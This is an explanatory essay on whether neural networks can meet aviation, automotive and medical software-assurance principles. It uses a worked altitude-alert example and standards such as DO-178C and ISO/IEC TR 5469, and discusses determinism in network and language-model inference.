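# Should learned systems fit established safety-assurance principles, or should the principles change?

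## How critical software is assured, and how a neural network differs

Safety assurance means justifying, with evidence and argument, the claim that a system will fail dangerously no more often than a stated bound. Makers of aircraft, cars, medical devices and nuclear shutdown systems all do it, and in aviation a regulator reviews the result before the aircraft goes into service. These industries have settled on much the same assurance principles for software: the program should behave predictably, every part of it should trace to a written requirement, and its makers should check it thoroughly. These principles developed around programs that people write line by line. A learned system, of which the neural network is the main example today, gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. Learned systems meet the principles poorly, and engineers and regulators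 disagree about whether the systems should be made to fit the principles or the principles should change.

### Hazards, requirements and levels

A hazard is a situation that carries too great a risk of harm, such as two aircraft at the same height on crossing tracks, or a drug pump running at ten times the prescribed rate. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the usual process for dealing with hazards. Engineers list them, change the design to remove or mitigate each one, and then look for new hazards introduced by the changes, such as the failure of a fire-suppression system. They also look for harmful interactions between parts that each work as intended. After several rounds, they have requirements that state what the system must achieve in the world, but not how.

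In validation, engineers check that the requirements are the right ones, meaning that a system that met them all would be safe in its real environment. In verification, they check that the finished product meets those requirements. Verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, because it compares one written thing with another. Validation relies on assumptions about the environment, which Bloomfield and Rushby count among the most error-prone parts of the whole process.

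The amount of checking software needs depends on how bad a failure would be. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failures into five classes, and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives each class an allowed probability for large aircraft. Each class also has an assurance level, which sets how rigorous the development work must be. The levels run from A for catastrophic failures to E for failures with no effect on safety, according to Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017).

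| Class of failure | Worst effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10,000,000 | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | about 1 in 1,000 | D |
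| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no limit | E |

The bounds come from accident records. For light single-engine aeroplanes, the FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011) starts from about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in poor visibility. It attributes a tenth of these accidents to failures of the aeroplane's systems, or one per 100,000 hours, and divides that rate among roughly ten kinds of potentially catastrophic failure. Each kind may therefore occur at most once per million hours. This bound is a thousand times looser than the one in the table, and Level C is enough for the aeroplane's most critical software.

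A software level determines how thoroughly engineers must look for mistakes during development. It is not a measured failure rate, because no feasible amount of testing could by itself show that Level A software fails as rarely as once in a billion hours. Engineers can test every case for a simple device, but for a complex one, the FAA notes, they may be unable even to determine all the states the system can be in. They therefore rely on the development process, working systematically to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, design and code.

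### An altitude alert from hazard to approval

Every airliner has a small function that sounds a warning if the aircraft strays from the altitude the crew selected. An unnoticed drift is a collision hazard in the upper airspace where air traffic control separates aircraft by only 1,000 feet.

Hazard analysis covers each way the alert could fail, whether by staying silent, sounding late, or sounding for no reason. Some failures are worse than others. In a sample analysis for light aircraft flying on instruments, the FAA rates the total loss of the altitude display as hazardous, but a display that misleads the pilot without warning as catastrophic. A pilot who sees a blank screen can at least look for help elsewhere. For the equipment that keeps an aircraft at its height in the upper airspace, *CS ACNS.E.RVSM.020 Integrity* (2013), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), sets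 the class at major. If the alert takes the same class as the equipment around it, its software is Level C.

EASA's *CS ACNS.E.RVSM.010 Required functions* (2013) requires an alert to the crew when the displayed altitude differs from the selected one by 200 feet or more. Software engineers would treat this as a high-level requirement, a statement of behaviour at the software's boundary, and refine it into low-level requirements. Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* describes low-level requirements as detailed enough for a programmer to write the code directly from them. Here, they might be to subtract the selected altitude from the displayed altitude, drop the sign, and set the alert if the result is at least 200.

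```
deviation = displayed_altitude - selected_altitude
alert = abs(deviation) >= 200
```

Engineers record links from the requirement to these two lines and to the tests that check them, and back again. This is traceability. The tests come from the requirement: at 199 feet the alert must be silent, at 200 it must sound, and both must hold below the selected altitude as well as above it. A programmer who forgot to drop the sign would pass the tests above and fail the ones below. (The installed equipment gets more latitude than the code, since EASA allows the alert a tolerance of 50 feet either way.)

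Suppose a colleague left in a branch from an older product that mutes the alert whenever the landing gear is down. No requirement covers this branch, so no test based on the requirements runs it, and the alert passes every one of those tests. Engineers therefore also measure structural coverage, the share of the program's code or logic that the tests have exercised. This measurement shows that the branch never ran, and engineers must then find the requirement it belongs to or remove it. Bloomfield and Rushby accordingly split verification into three tasks: showing that the specification matches the requirements, that the code matches the specification, and that any code without a corresponding requirement does no harm.

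Approval is the last step, but the applicant prepares for it from the start by filing a plan. The applicant must then meet every objective that applies at Level C and keep records that show it has done so. The regulator may ask for these records at any time.

### Standards, safety cases and operating conditions

For aircraft, those objectives come from DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA issued in 2011. Its European equivalent is ED-12C. DO-178C lists objectives for each stage of software work, activities that would meet them, and the evidence that would show they have been met. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts the standard as one way, but not the only way, to gain approval, and requires applicants who choose it to follow it in full.

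ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, including their software. It grades hazards by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still control the car. Its levels run in the opposite order to aviation's, with D the strictest. IEC 62304, first published in 2006, sets out the life cycle of medical-device software, from planning to maintenance after sale. Its classes run from A, where a failure cannot injure anyone, to C, where a failure could kill or seriously injure someone.

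Someone who follows such a standard gathers much evidence, but may never write down why it shows that the system is safe. A safety case gives that reasoning as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has three parts. The claim is the statement to be supported, for example that the altitude alert will miss a 200-foot deviation no more than once in 100,000 flight hours. The evidence consists of observations and measurements, such as test results, coverage figures and hardware failure rates. The argument connects the two, usually by breaking the claim into smaller ones (the requirement is right, the code meets it, nothing else in the code interferes) until each rests on evidence. DO-178C contains such an argument implicitly, and NASA's Explicate '78 project, which the FAA commissioned, reconstructed it as an explicit safety case.

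Every such claim holds only under certain conditions. The operational design domain specifies the conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. For a self-driving car, it may include types of road, speeds, weather and hours of the day. For altitude equipment, it can be a few numbers. EASA sets the outer limits for its accuracy rules at 29,000 and 41,000 feet, with further limits on speed and weight. With learned systems, engineers can also use the domain to choose data. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Darren Cofer of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace outlined a process that an aviation standards committee was drafting, in which engineers derive the domain from the requirements and then choose training and testing data to cover it.

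### What a neural network consists of

A neural network is a calculation made of many small, similar steps called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds another number called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves other sums unchanged. Engineers decide the architecture, which consists of the number of neurons, their connections and the function. A training procedure then sets the weights and biases, which are called the parameters.

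Three neurons are enough for the altitude alert. Two of them take as input *d*, the deviation in hundreds of feet, which is positive when the aircraft is too high. The third combines their results into a score, and the alert sounds if the score is zero or more.

```
h1 = max(0, w1*d + b1)
h2 = max(0, w2*d + b2)
alert = v1*h1 + v2*h2 + c >= 0
```

That is the whole program, and a reviewer could check it in a minute. It doesn't contain the number 200 or mention altitude. Its behavior depends on seven numbers, and the table gives three made-up sets of them for illustration.

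| w1 | b1 | w2 | b2 | v1 | v2 | c | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | Alerts from 200 feet, above or below |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | Alerts from 200 feet above, never below |
| 0.83 | −0.11 | −1.27 | 0.09 | 1.31 | 0.74 | −2.03 | Alerts from about 200 feet above and 209 feet below |

The first two rows differ in only one number, but the second describes a dangerous device. The third looks more like the result of real training. It is within the 50-foot tolerance, but a reader needs algebra to check this, and no single one of its seven numbers represents the 200-foot limit.

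Training starts from a set of example deviations, each labelled with whether the alert should sound. Suppose the parameters currently have the values in the second row, and the next example is an aircraft 300 feet too low, so that *d* is −3. Then h1 is 0, h2 is 3 and the score is −2, so the alert stays silent when it should sound. Each unit added to v2 would add 3 to the score, so the training procedure raises v2 a little. A rise of 0.1 would bring the score to −1.7. The procedure calculates how the score changes with each of the seven parameters and moves each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over many examples, many times, until the errors are small enough.

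The examples therefore take the place of the programmer's requirement, and a gap in them acts like a missing requirement. If the procedure starts again from the second row without any examples in which the aircraft is too low, v2 stays at 0, because h2 is zero whenever *d* is positive and so no example causes v2 to change. The finished alert then never sounds below the selected altitude, however far the aircraft sinks. Tests drawn from the same data would all pass. This is unintended behaviour, meaning behaviour that no requirement specified, like the muted branch in the hand-written version, except that here there is no stray line of code to find.

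Once training ends, engineers usually fix the parameters, producing a frozen model. Running this model on new inputs is called inference. Training and inference often take place on different machines. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that training uses powerful computers on the ground while inference runs on limited hardware in the aircraft, and that moving the model from one to the other can introduce small discrepancies unless engineers control the process closely.

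An altitude alert doesn't need a network, because two lines of ordinary code do the job better. Networks are useful where people cannot write the rule down, as in recognising an obstacle through fog, or where the conventional calculation is too demanding for the onboard computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues give an example of the second case from Collins Aerospace, a compact network that suggests efficient cruising altitudes to the pilot. Networks that interpret camera images are built in the same way as the three-neuron alert, but they can have many millions of parameters, too many to work through the algebra by hand.

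Learned systems strain three of the assurance principles in particular:

- Determinism, the demand that the same inputs in the same state always produce the same outputs, should catch faults that come and go, and that a single passed test would miss.
- Traceable requirements, with links from each requirement to code and tests and back, should catch both functions that the makers forgot and functions that nobody asked for.
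- Thorough verification, by tests, reviews and coverage measurement, should catch mistakes in the parts of a program that ordinary use seldom reaches.

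## The two positions and the arguments for them

A neural network can contain the faults that the established principles exist to catch. The altitude alert that never sounded below the selected altitude had such a fault, and no engineer would call it safe. People who want to constrain learned systems and people who want to adapt the principles agree about this, but disagree about what could show that such a fault is absent.

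The argument for constraining goes like this:

1. Critical systems must fail so rarely that testing alone cannot show they are safe enough.
2. The rest of the confidence has to come from knowing how the system works.
3. Nobody can get that knowledge about an unrestricted neural network.
4. So engineers should restrict networks until they can get it, or keep networks out of critical roles.

And the argument for adapting:

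1. The assurance principles are means to an end, which is a system that rarely fails dangerously.
2. Other kinds of evidence can serve that end.
3. Some useful tasks, such as recognising pedestrians, have no complete specification and no adequate solution without learning.
4. Refusing to approve useful systems also costs lives.
5. So regulators should accept the new evidence and approve learned systems that have it.

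Most of these premises are compatible. Someone can believe both that testing isn't enough and that rules are only means to an end. The two positions directly conflict over whether the confidence that testing can't provide must come from knowing how the system works or can come from other evidence.

### The argument for constraining

Hardly anyone disputes the arithmetic behind the claim about testing. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a system that has run for *n* hours without failing has roughly even odds of lasting another *n*, if engineers know nothing else about it. A better objection is that the claim doesn't apply to every system, because many functions can tolerate far more than one failure in a billion hours. For modest targets, such as aviation's bound for minor failures, Bloomfield and Rushby think testing and operating experience, with some analysis, can support a plausible case.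 Engineers use hazard analysis to determine which functions the claim applies to.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the rest of the confidence should come from knowing how the system works, because failures come from faults. Engineers who have examined a design closely, and have good grounds to think it contains few or no faults, can infer that it will rarely fail. Test results are then stronger evidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that *n* failure-free hours support a forecast of about 10*n* more.

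People are the obvious counterexample to the premise. Airlines trust pilots without tracing their skill to written requirements, relying instead on examinations, simulator checks, logged hours and a second pilot. A defender of the premise can answer that people have long experience of how other people fail, whereas a new network may fail in unfamiliar ways. Settling the matter would require comparing the failure rates of components that engineers had analysed from the inside with those of equally critical components that they had only tested. Aviation's good record can't supply this comparison, because engineers normally both analyse and test its critical software.

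The claim that nobody can understand an unrestricted network seems well supported for now, but further research could change that. Training may set billions of weights, and Bloomfield and Rushby know of no strong method to guarantee that a network which works on its training examples will work on similar ones. They acknowledge that researchers have begun to associate clusters of neurons with recognisable concepts, but consider this some way short of what assurance needs. A good test would be whether engineers can predict a network's failures by inspecting it. If they could list in advance the situations in which a pedestrian detector will miss somebody, and road trials then confirmed the list and added almost nothing to it, the claim would be false for that detector.

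Even if all three premises are true, restricting the network helps only if it can still perform its task. For example, a detector that engineers fully understand is not obviously safer if it misses more pedestrians than an unrestricted one.

### The argument for adapting

The claim that rules are means to an end is the least controversial in either list. The FAA already allows alternatives to DO-178C. But a rule may do more than its users realise. Coverage measurement exposed the leftover landing-gear branch in the hand-written altitude alert without anyone having to imagine it first. An engineer who replaced that measurement with a list of known hazards would have lost this protection, perhaps without noticing. Anyone who wants to replace a rule therefore needs to write down everything it was for first.

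The case for changing the principles depends mainly on the claim that other kinds of evidence can show a system is safe. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, argue for starting with claims about how the system behaves and supporting them with any suitable evidence, such as tests, operating experience, analysis of the product, or compliance with a standard. They favour this partly because autonomous systems lack validated standards. But when they looked for evidence for an experimental self-driving vehicle, they found the available mathematical checking techniques too immature to justify the claims they wanted to make. Their paper supports a more flexible form of argument, but it also suggests that the evidence such an argument needs may be missing.

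There is a further worry, which is that evidence can pile up without telling anyone much. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend asking how well a piece of evidence discriminates between a claim and its opposite. One measure they use, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares how likely the evidence *e* would be if the claim *c* were true and if it were false:

```
weight = (P(e | c) - P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))
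```

Suppose the claim is that the alert trained without examples of low flight works both above and below the selected altitude. The alert passes every test drawn from the same data, but a good network would too. The probability of passing is therefore close to 1 whether the claim is true or false, and the weight is close to 0, even with many thousands of tests. A single test 300 feet below the selected altitude separates the two cases, so its weight is close to 1, but an engineer has to think of that test first. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend rough judgements of these values over precise numbers.

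Researchers could test the new kinds of evidence by training a batch of networks, leaving known gaps in the data for some of them, and giving the whole batch to assessors who don't know which are defective. If the assessors could reliably identify the defective networks from the evidence, the case for adapting the principles would be much stronger. If they approved good and defective networks alike, the evidence would be worth little, however much of it there was.

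ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) itself uses the pedestrian example to illustrate a task without a complete specification. The safety goal of detecting every pedestrian on the road is easy to state, but it is much harder to define all the cases it covers, such as a person in a wheelchair. The same document also contains a counterexample, in which some industrial standards specify the detection of people in measurable terms. A certain number of pixels or samples must return a value within a stated tolerance, whatever technology does the detecting. That may suit a factory, where a machine can stop for anything that enters its danger zone, but a car that did the same on a busy street would hardly move.

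Engineers can sometimes change the task instead. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus that runs on its own isolated track, so it doesn't need sophisticated learned perception. Engineers can test the premise that a given task needs a learned system by making a serious attempt to specify the task and solve it conventionally, then comparing the result with the learned system under the same conditions.

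The argument from lives lost is strongest for cars. Bloomfield and Rushby put road deaths in the United States at about 40,000 a year. If a self-driving system could cut that by a tenth (an invented figure), about 4,000 more people would die each year that regulators kept it off all roads. The objection is that nobody can count on that reduction until someone has demonstrated it, which requires solving the same assurance problem. An unsafe system would also kill people. Comparing crash records from deployed cars with those of human drivers in the same conditions would show how much the system changes the death rate. The argument is weaker for airliners, which already crash so rarely that replacing a working system with a learned one could save few lives.

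### Writing down what the rules are for

The purpose of a principle is distinct from the measure engineers use to serve it. In traceability, the measure is a set of documented links, and the purpose is to catch missing and unintended functions. An engineer could satisfy the measure by linking the 200-foot requirement to all seven numbers in the three-neuron alert, yet learn nothing about whether the alert works.

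The three Overarching Properties are an attempt to state the purposes without specifying the measures. Bloomfield and Rushby based their three verification tasks on them. The FAA and NASA are considering the properties as the basis for another way to approve software that existing guidelines cannot cover.

| Property | What it demands | In the hand-written altitude alert |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want | 200 feet is the right limit, and it applies both above and below |
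| Correctness | The implementation is correct with respect to the defined behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions | The two lines of code raise the alert when they should |
| Innocuity | Any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact | The leftover landing-gear branch violates this |

None of these properties mentions traceability or coverage. An applicant may use both to argue that a system has the properties, and may use something else if it works.

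Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) applied the properties to a neural network in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, an FAA-sponsored study led by GE Aerospace. They imagined a system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown, which might serve as a backup if the pilots were incapacitated, and assumed that it needed Level A. Three cameras each feed a network that estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. A flight management system compares the three estimates and passes steering commands to the autopilot. The network is tiny by modern standards and takes an image of 8 by 16 pixels. Other researchers had trained it on about 179,000 images of one runway in a flight simulator.

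For intent, the team treated the training data as part of the definition of the system's behaviour, so one of their requirements is that the data include all known non-hostile variations in the input that could affect the network's output. For correctness, they called for a separate dataset that the developers never see, and checks on both the trained network and the version installed on its final hardware.

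Paul and colleagues had more difficulty with innocuity, because a network has no separate branch of code that engineers can identify as unrequired. They therefore looked for harmful behaviours instead of unrequired parts. Their approach requires engineers to identify every way the network could contribute to an accident and address each with a requirement on the network component or on the equipment that receives its output.

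This is a sensible move, but it weakens the property. Innocuity as first defined includes unforeseen harm, but the new version covers only harms listed in advance. Paul and colleagues concede that such a list is hard to prove complete for a system that operates in the real world. Their own example has such a gap. The flight management system must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row, but this requirement doesn't apply if the networks agree on a wrong answer. That could plausibly happen at night, when all three cameras are looking at the same dark runway. The network's squared error at night was four to six times its squared error in other conditions.

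The team showed that engineers can state a Level A argument for a network in terms of the properties, but they did not supply the evidence its premises need. For example, they left open how to assign a failure probability to a network and how to test whether a dataset represents a complicated environment. Their report is research that the FAA has not adopted as policy.

### Guarding as a third answer

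Constraining and adapting both aim for a network that engineers can trust with a critical job. Engineers can also use a network without trusting it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum based on how much the safety case relies on the learned component behaving well. At the "trustworthiness" end, the case relies on this fully, and engineers justify that through careful training, testing and built-in safeguards. At the "dependability" end, the case doesn't rely on it at all. Engineers assume the component may do anything and put it under a separately assured guard that checks or overrides it.

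In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) sum this up by saying that engineers should aim for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI", a contrast they take from Winther and Fredriksen. They observe that the more of a system consists of AI, the more its makers tend to rely on making the AI itself trustworthy, and they think the reverse should be true.

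Someone who takes this view can accept every premise in the argument for constraining and still reject its conclusion. A network that nobody can understand need not stay out of a critical system, because the system's safety need not depend on the network. However, some guards are hard to build without learning. A conventional navigation system can detect whether a drone has left its permitted airspace, but a guard that protects pedestrians has to recognize them. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, which is why they describe a spectrum and say that both perspectives are needed.

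### Earlier rounds of the same dispute

Software engineers have argued over new techniques before, and the rules have often changed. RTCA, for example, published three supplements alongside DO-178C that adjust the standard's objectives for particular techniques.

- DO-331 covers model-based development, in which engineers draw a model of the software and may generate code from it. They must trace the model itself to the requirements it came from.
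- DO-332 covers object-oriented code, in which the routine that runs can depend on the type of object the program is handling at that moment. Engineers have to show that one type can safely stand in for another.
- DO-333 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. A proof can replace some tests, but it doesn't run the code, so structural coverage cannot expose unrequired code in the usual way. The supplement sets out other activities to find it.

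DO-333 is the best precedent for adapting, because its drafters kept the purpose of coverage but changed the measure. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems across many industries, has changed similarly. IEC (2024) issued a specification on mathematical and logical techniques for software. A technical report on object-oriented languages followed in 2025. It mostly formalised practices that many developers had already adopted, according to the software consultancy Gofore (2025).

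These precedents are limited because an engineer can read a proof, a model or an object-oriented program, and proof was arguably better evidence than what it replaced. Off-the-shelf software is a closer parallel, since the buyer often cannot find out how its makers developed it. Bloomfield and Rushby note that their approach closely resembles the methods engineers developed for using such software, including "software of uncertain pedigree", in critical systems. That history supports using guards rather than changing what counts as evidence of a component's quality.

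The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also has an entry on AI, in a table that lists design techniques with a recommendation for each at four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. ISO/IEC reproduce the entry's title as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and it appears among other techniques for handling faults, such as graceful degradation. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post from Analog Devices, summarises the entry as advising against AI at every level above SIL 1 and taking no position at SIL 1. People sometimes take the entry as a general verdict on AI, but going by its wording, it concerns AI that corrects a system's errors and has little bearing on a network that detects pedestrians. The post also quotes another part of the 2010 edition, which is favourable to AI that supports supervision in a separate channel.

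The entry still stands, but ISO/IEC reported in 2024 that it was under review, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the next edition. Railway engineers are making a similar adjustment through a proposed amendment to their software standard, *Railway Applications*, which would acknowledge the potential of AI in areas that are not critical to safety.

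### Sorting systems by whether the standards apply

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts AI technology into three classes, which offers a way to break the question into parts.

| Class | Can existing safety standards apply? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes, developers can build and review the technology under them | Apply them |
| II | Only partly, but developers can identify further methods that achieve the required safety properties | Apply them and add the further methods |
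| III | No, and no known methods fill the gap | No accepted route for any use that could affect safety |

A product can contain components from more than one class. The C++ libraries that run a neural network are Class I, because engineers can review them like any other code, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III. The Class I parts still benefit from ordinary checks. When Bloomfield and colleagues ran a conventional code-analysis tool on YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program, they found memory leaks and missing checks that could cause the program to load wrong but plausible weights.

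The classes describe what people currently know how to do, so a technology can move between them. ISO/IEC suggest that engineers could treat a model as Class I if its behaviour became completely explainable to humans. In these terms, those who would constrain a network are trying to bring it into Class I, while those who would adapt the principles are trying to work out how to assure technologies in Class II.

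The report also grades how a system uses the technology. Level A covers AI inside a safety function, and Level B covers AI that helps to develop one. Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and Level D covers AI that engineers have isolated so well that it has no effect. One of the report's examples of Level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, which a bad network under a guard does. A Class III network at Level C has no accepted route, so on this reading a guard alone would not be enough to admit it.

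The weak point is Class II, where existing standards cover part of the work and developers must find an "appropriate set of requirements" for the rest. The report describes many candidate methods but does not settle how much evidence is enough, which is the question the two sides disagree about.

Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to be firmer. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, the first part will set requirements for engineers to use alongside existing safety standards. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will contain worked examples, and was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. The next edition of IEC 61508 should connect to TS 22440. Its draft scope, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related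 systems. Part 1*, covers Class I software directly and Class II software in combination with TS 22440. For Class III, it includes only a note that safety integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs the software.

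## Determinism, and whether an approved model may change

A neural network that failed the demand for determinism could pass a test by luck, but networks mostly don't deserve their reputation for failing it. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a trained network's outputs reflect patterns in its training data but aren't random.

People use "deterministic" for at least six different properties, and a frozen network has only some of them.

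| Property | Does a frozen network have it? | What engineers can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The same input gives the same output on one machine | Yes, if the machine always does the arithmetic in the same order | Fix the order, at some cost in speed |
| Different hardware gives the same output | Often not, because of rounding | Approve one combination of hardware and software, or use more precise arithmetic |
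| Running time has a known limit | Yes for most networks, but not for a language model that writes answers of any length | Limit the length of the answer |
| Repeating the training gives the same network | This depends on the training procedure, and often fails | Control the data order, random numbers and arithmetic |
| A small change in the input causes only a small change in the output | Not reliably | Test for it, or prove it for small networks |
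| Behaviour stays the same after approval | Yes, but the world around it may change | Monitor it, and control updates |

### How the order of addition changes a result

Once frozen, the three-neuron altitude alert will give the same score for a 300-foot deviation every time, as long as the computer adds the numbers in the same order. A different order can change the score because computers round.

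Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and drops the rest. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from an AI company, explains this with a decimal format that keeps three digits. In this format, 1,230 plus 23.4 makes 1,250, because the exact answer of 1,253.4 has too many digits to store. Now suppose a neuron has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

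```
(1000 + 4) + 4:   1004 rounds to 1000, then 1004 rounds to 1000 again
1000 + (4 + 4):   4 + 4 = 8, then 1008 rounds to 1010
```

The same numbers give results that differ by 10. An alert set to sound at scores of 1,005 or more would stay silent with the first order and sound with the second. Real computers keep more digits, so the errors are usually far smaller, but they don't vanish. When Thinking Machines Lab added one set of eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different results, all within a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of the true sum, which was zero.

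Errors this small matter only when a result is very close to the threshold for a decision. The third set of parameters for the altitude alert, the one that looked like the result of real training, happens to give a score of 0.0005 at 200 feet. The alert needs a score of at least zero, so a slightly larger rounding error could silence it there. But the score rises by about 1.09 for each further 100 feet, so an error of 0.0005 would shift the alert by only about half an inch, well within EASA's tolerance of 50 feet.

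### Why a language model gives different answers to the same question

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score, and the software usually picks one of the higher-scoring tokens at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same question should get the same answer each time.

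A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". Each new token depends on the ones before it, so answers that differ in one token tend to differ more as they continue.

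Thinking Machines Lab noted that a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large networks, gives exactly the same result every time it repeats the same matrix multiplication. Many people had blamed the design of GPUs for differences between runs. A GPU does many calculations at once, and if it adds up the results in whichever order they arrive, the rounding varies from run to run. This happens in some programs, but the lab noted that the calculations a language model uses to produce an answer normally avoid it.

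The variation comes mainly from how many other users' requests are processed at the same time. A server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is. To keep the whole chip occupied, the software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which can change the rounding. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers. For a single request, one part of the chip adds *a* and *b* while another adds *c* and *d*, and the chip then combines the two totals. For four requests, each part already has enough to do, so it adds all four numbers for one request in a row. What the other users write makes no difference. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) changed the text of neighbouring requests and never saw an effect on the request being tested.

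The server is therefore deterministic if we count every request it is handling as its input, but not if we count only one user's question. An engineer who tests a model on a quiet server and then runs it on a busy one has unintentionally changed the input.

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by making the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after the lab improved one component. The improved version took about 60% longer than the ordinary software, though the lab had made little effort to optimize its speed.

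Later measurements of how much determinism slows a server range widely. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests together. When just one of them needed a repeatable answer, the server's output fell by 56%, from 931 tokens per second to 415. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%, but Cankaya notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the deterministic software behind its V4 model.

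Other methods need less extra computation. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens in the ordinary, fast way, then recheck them in groups of a fixed size and redo the answer from the first mismatch. More than half of the requests needed no redoing. Zhao and colleagues pad every batch to the same size with dummy entries. This produced 15% to 324% more output than fixing the order of addition everywhere, but it wastes most of the chip's computation when there are few real requests.

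These costs affect companies that serve many users from shared computers. A flight computer that processes one camera image at a time always has a batch size of one, so it doesn't have this problem.

### Different hardware, running time and repeated training

None of these methods guarantees the same answer on a different kind of chip. Cankaya found that separate GPUs of the same model gave bit-for-bit identical results when the software and batch size were also the same. Results differed slightly between GPU models and after major updates to the software libraries. The only real randomness he found came from a few routines for compressed models.

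*Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, 2026) measured how much such differences matter in AlphaFold 3, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. The program generates several candidate structures and returns the one it ranks highest. Pazienza ran 300 predictions on two generations of Google's AI chips, with the same inputs and the same random numbers. The top-ranked structure changed in 18% of them, but the structures themselves hardly differed, and the top prediction switched between correct and incorrect in fewer than 4% of cases. Choosing new random numbers caused such a switch about 10% of the time. The changes seem to occur mainly when two candidates have almost the same score. With more precise arithmetic in the main part of the network, five types of chip agreed on nearly every prediction.

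For assurance, it's enough to test a network on the hardware that will run it. EASA follows this approach, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. The hardware and software in service must match those the applicant validated, and after any change the applicant must work out which parts of the assurance to repeat. An operator who switched to a newer chip to run the same model faster couldn't rely on the old approval.

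Running time is easier to limit for most neural networks than for much ordinary software. A network that takes an image of a fixed size does the same number of multiplications and additions for every image, whereas many conventional programs take more steps for some inputs than for others. Language models are an exception, because nobody knows beforehand how long an answer will be. Engineers can cap its length, at the risk of cutting it off. Making the output repeatable, which is another kind of determinism, may also make deadlines harder to meet. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, fixing the order of addition raised the time for a single step of text generation from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds.

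Repeating the training is harder than repeating an answer. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a common training step adds numbers in whichever order they arrive, and that one widely used way to avoid this takes 40% more computation. However, Pazienza cites RepDL, a software library that makes both training and inference repeatable to the last bit on different processors.

A regulator doesn't necessarily need training to be repeatable. It approves one particular set of parameters, which it can examine and test however they were produced. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to concentrate on the finished model. Repeatable training is most useful after something goes wrong. If engineers suspect that some mislabelled examples caused a fault, they can remove those examples and train again. But if training produces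 a different network each time anyway, they can't easily tell whether removing the examples fixed the fault or it disappeared by chance.

### Small changes in the input

Even the hand-written altitude alert can change its output abruptly after a small change in input, since it is silent at 199 feet and sounds at 200. The engineers want that abrupt change, but they worry about large changes in output when nothing relevant to the task has changed. For example, a pedestrian detector might miss a man because of a faint shadow on his coat.

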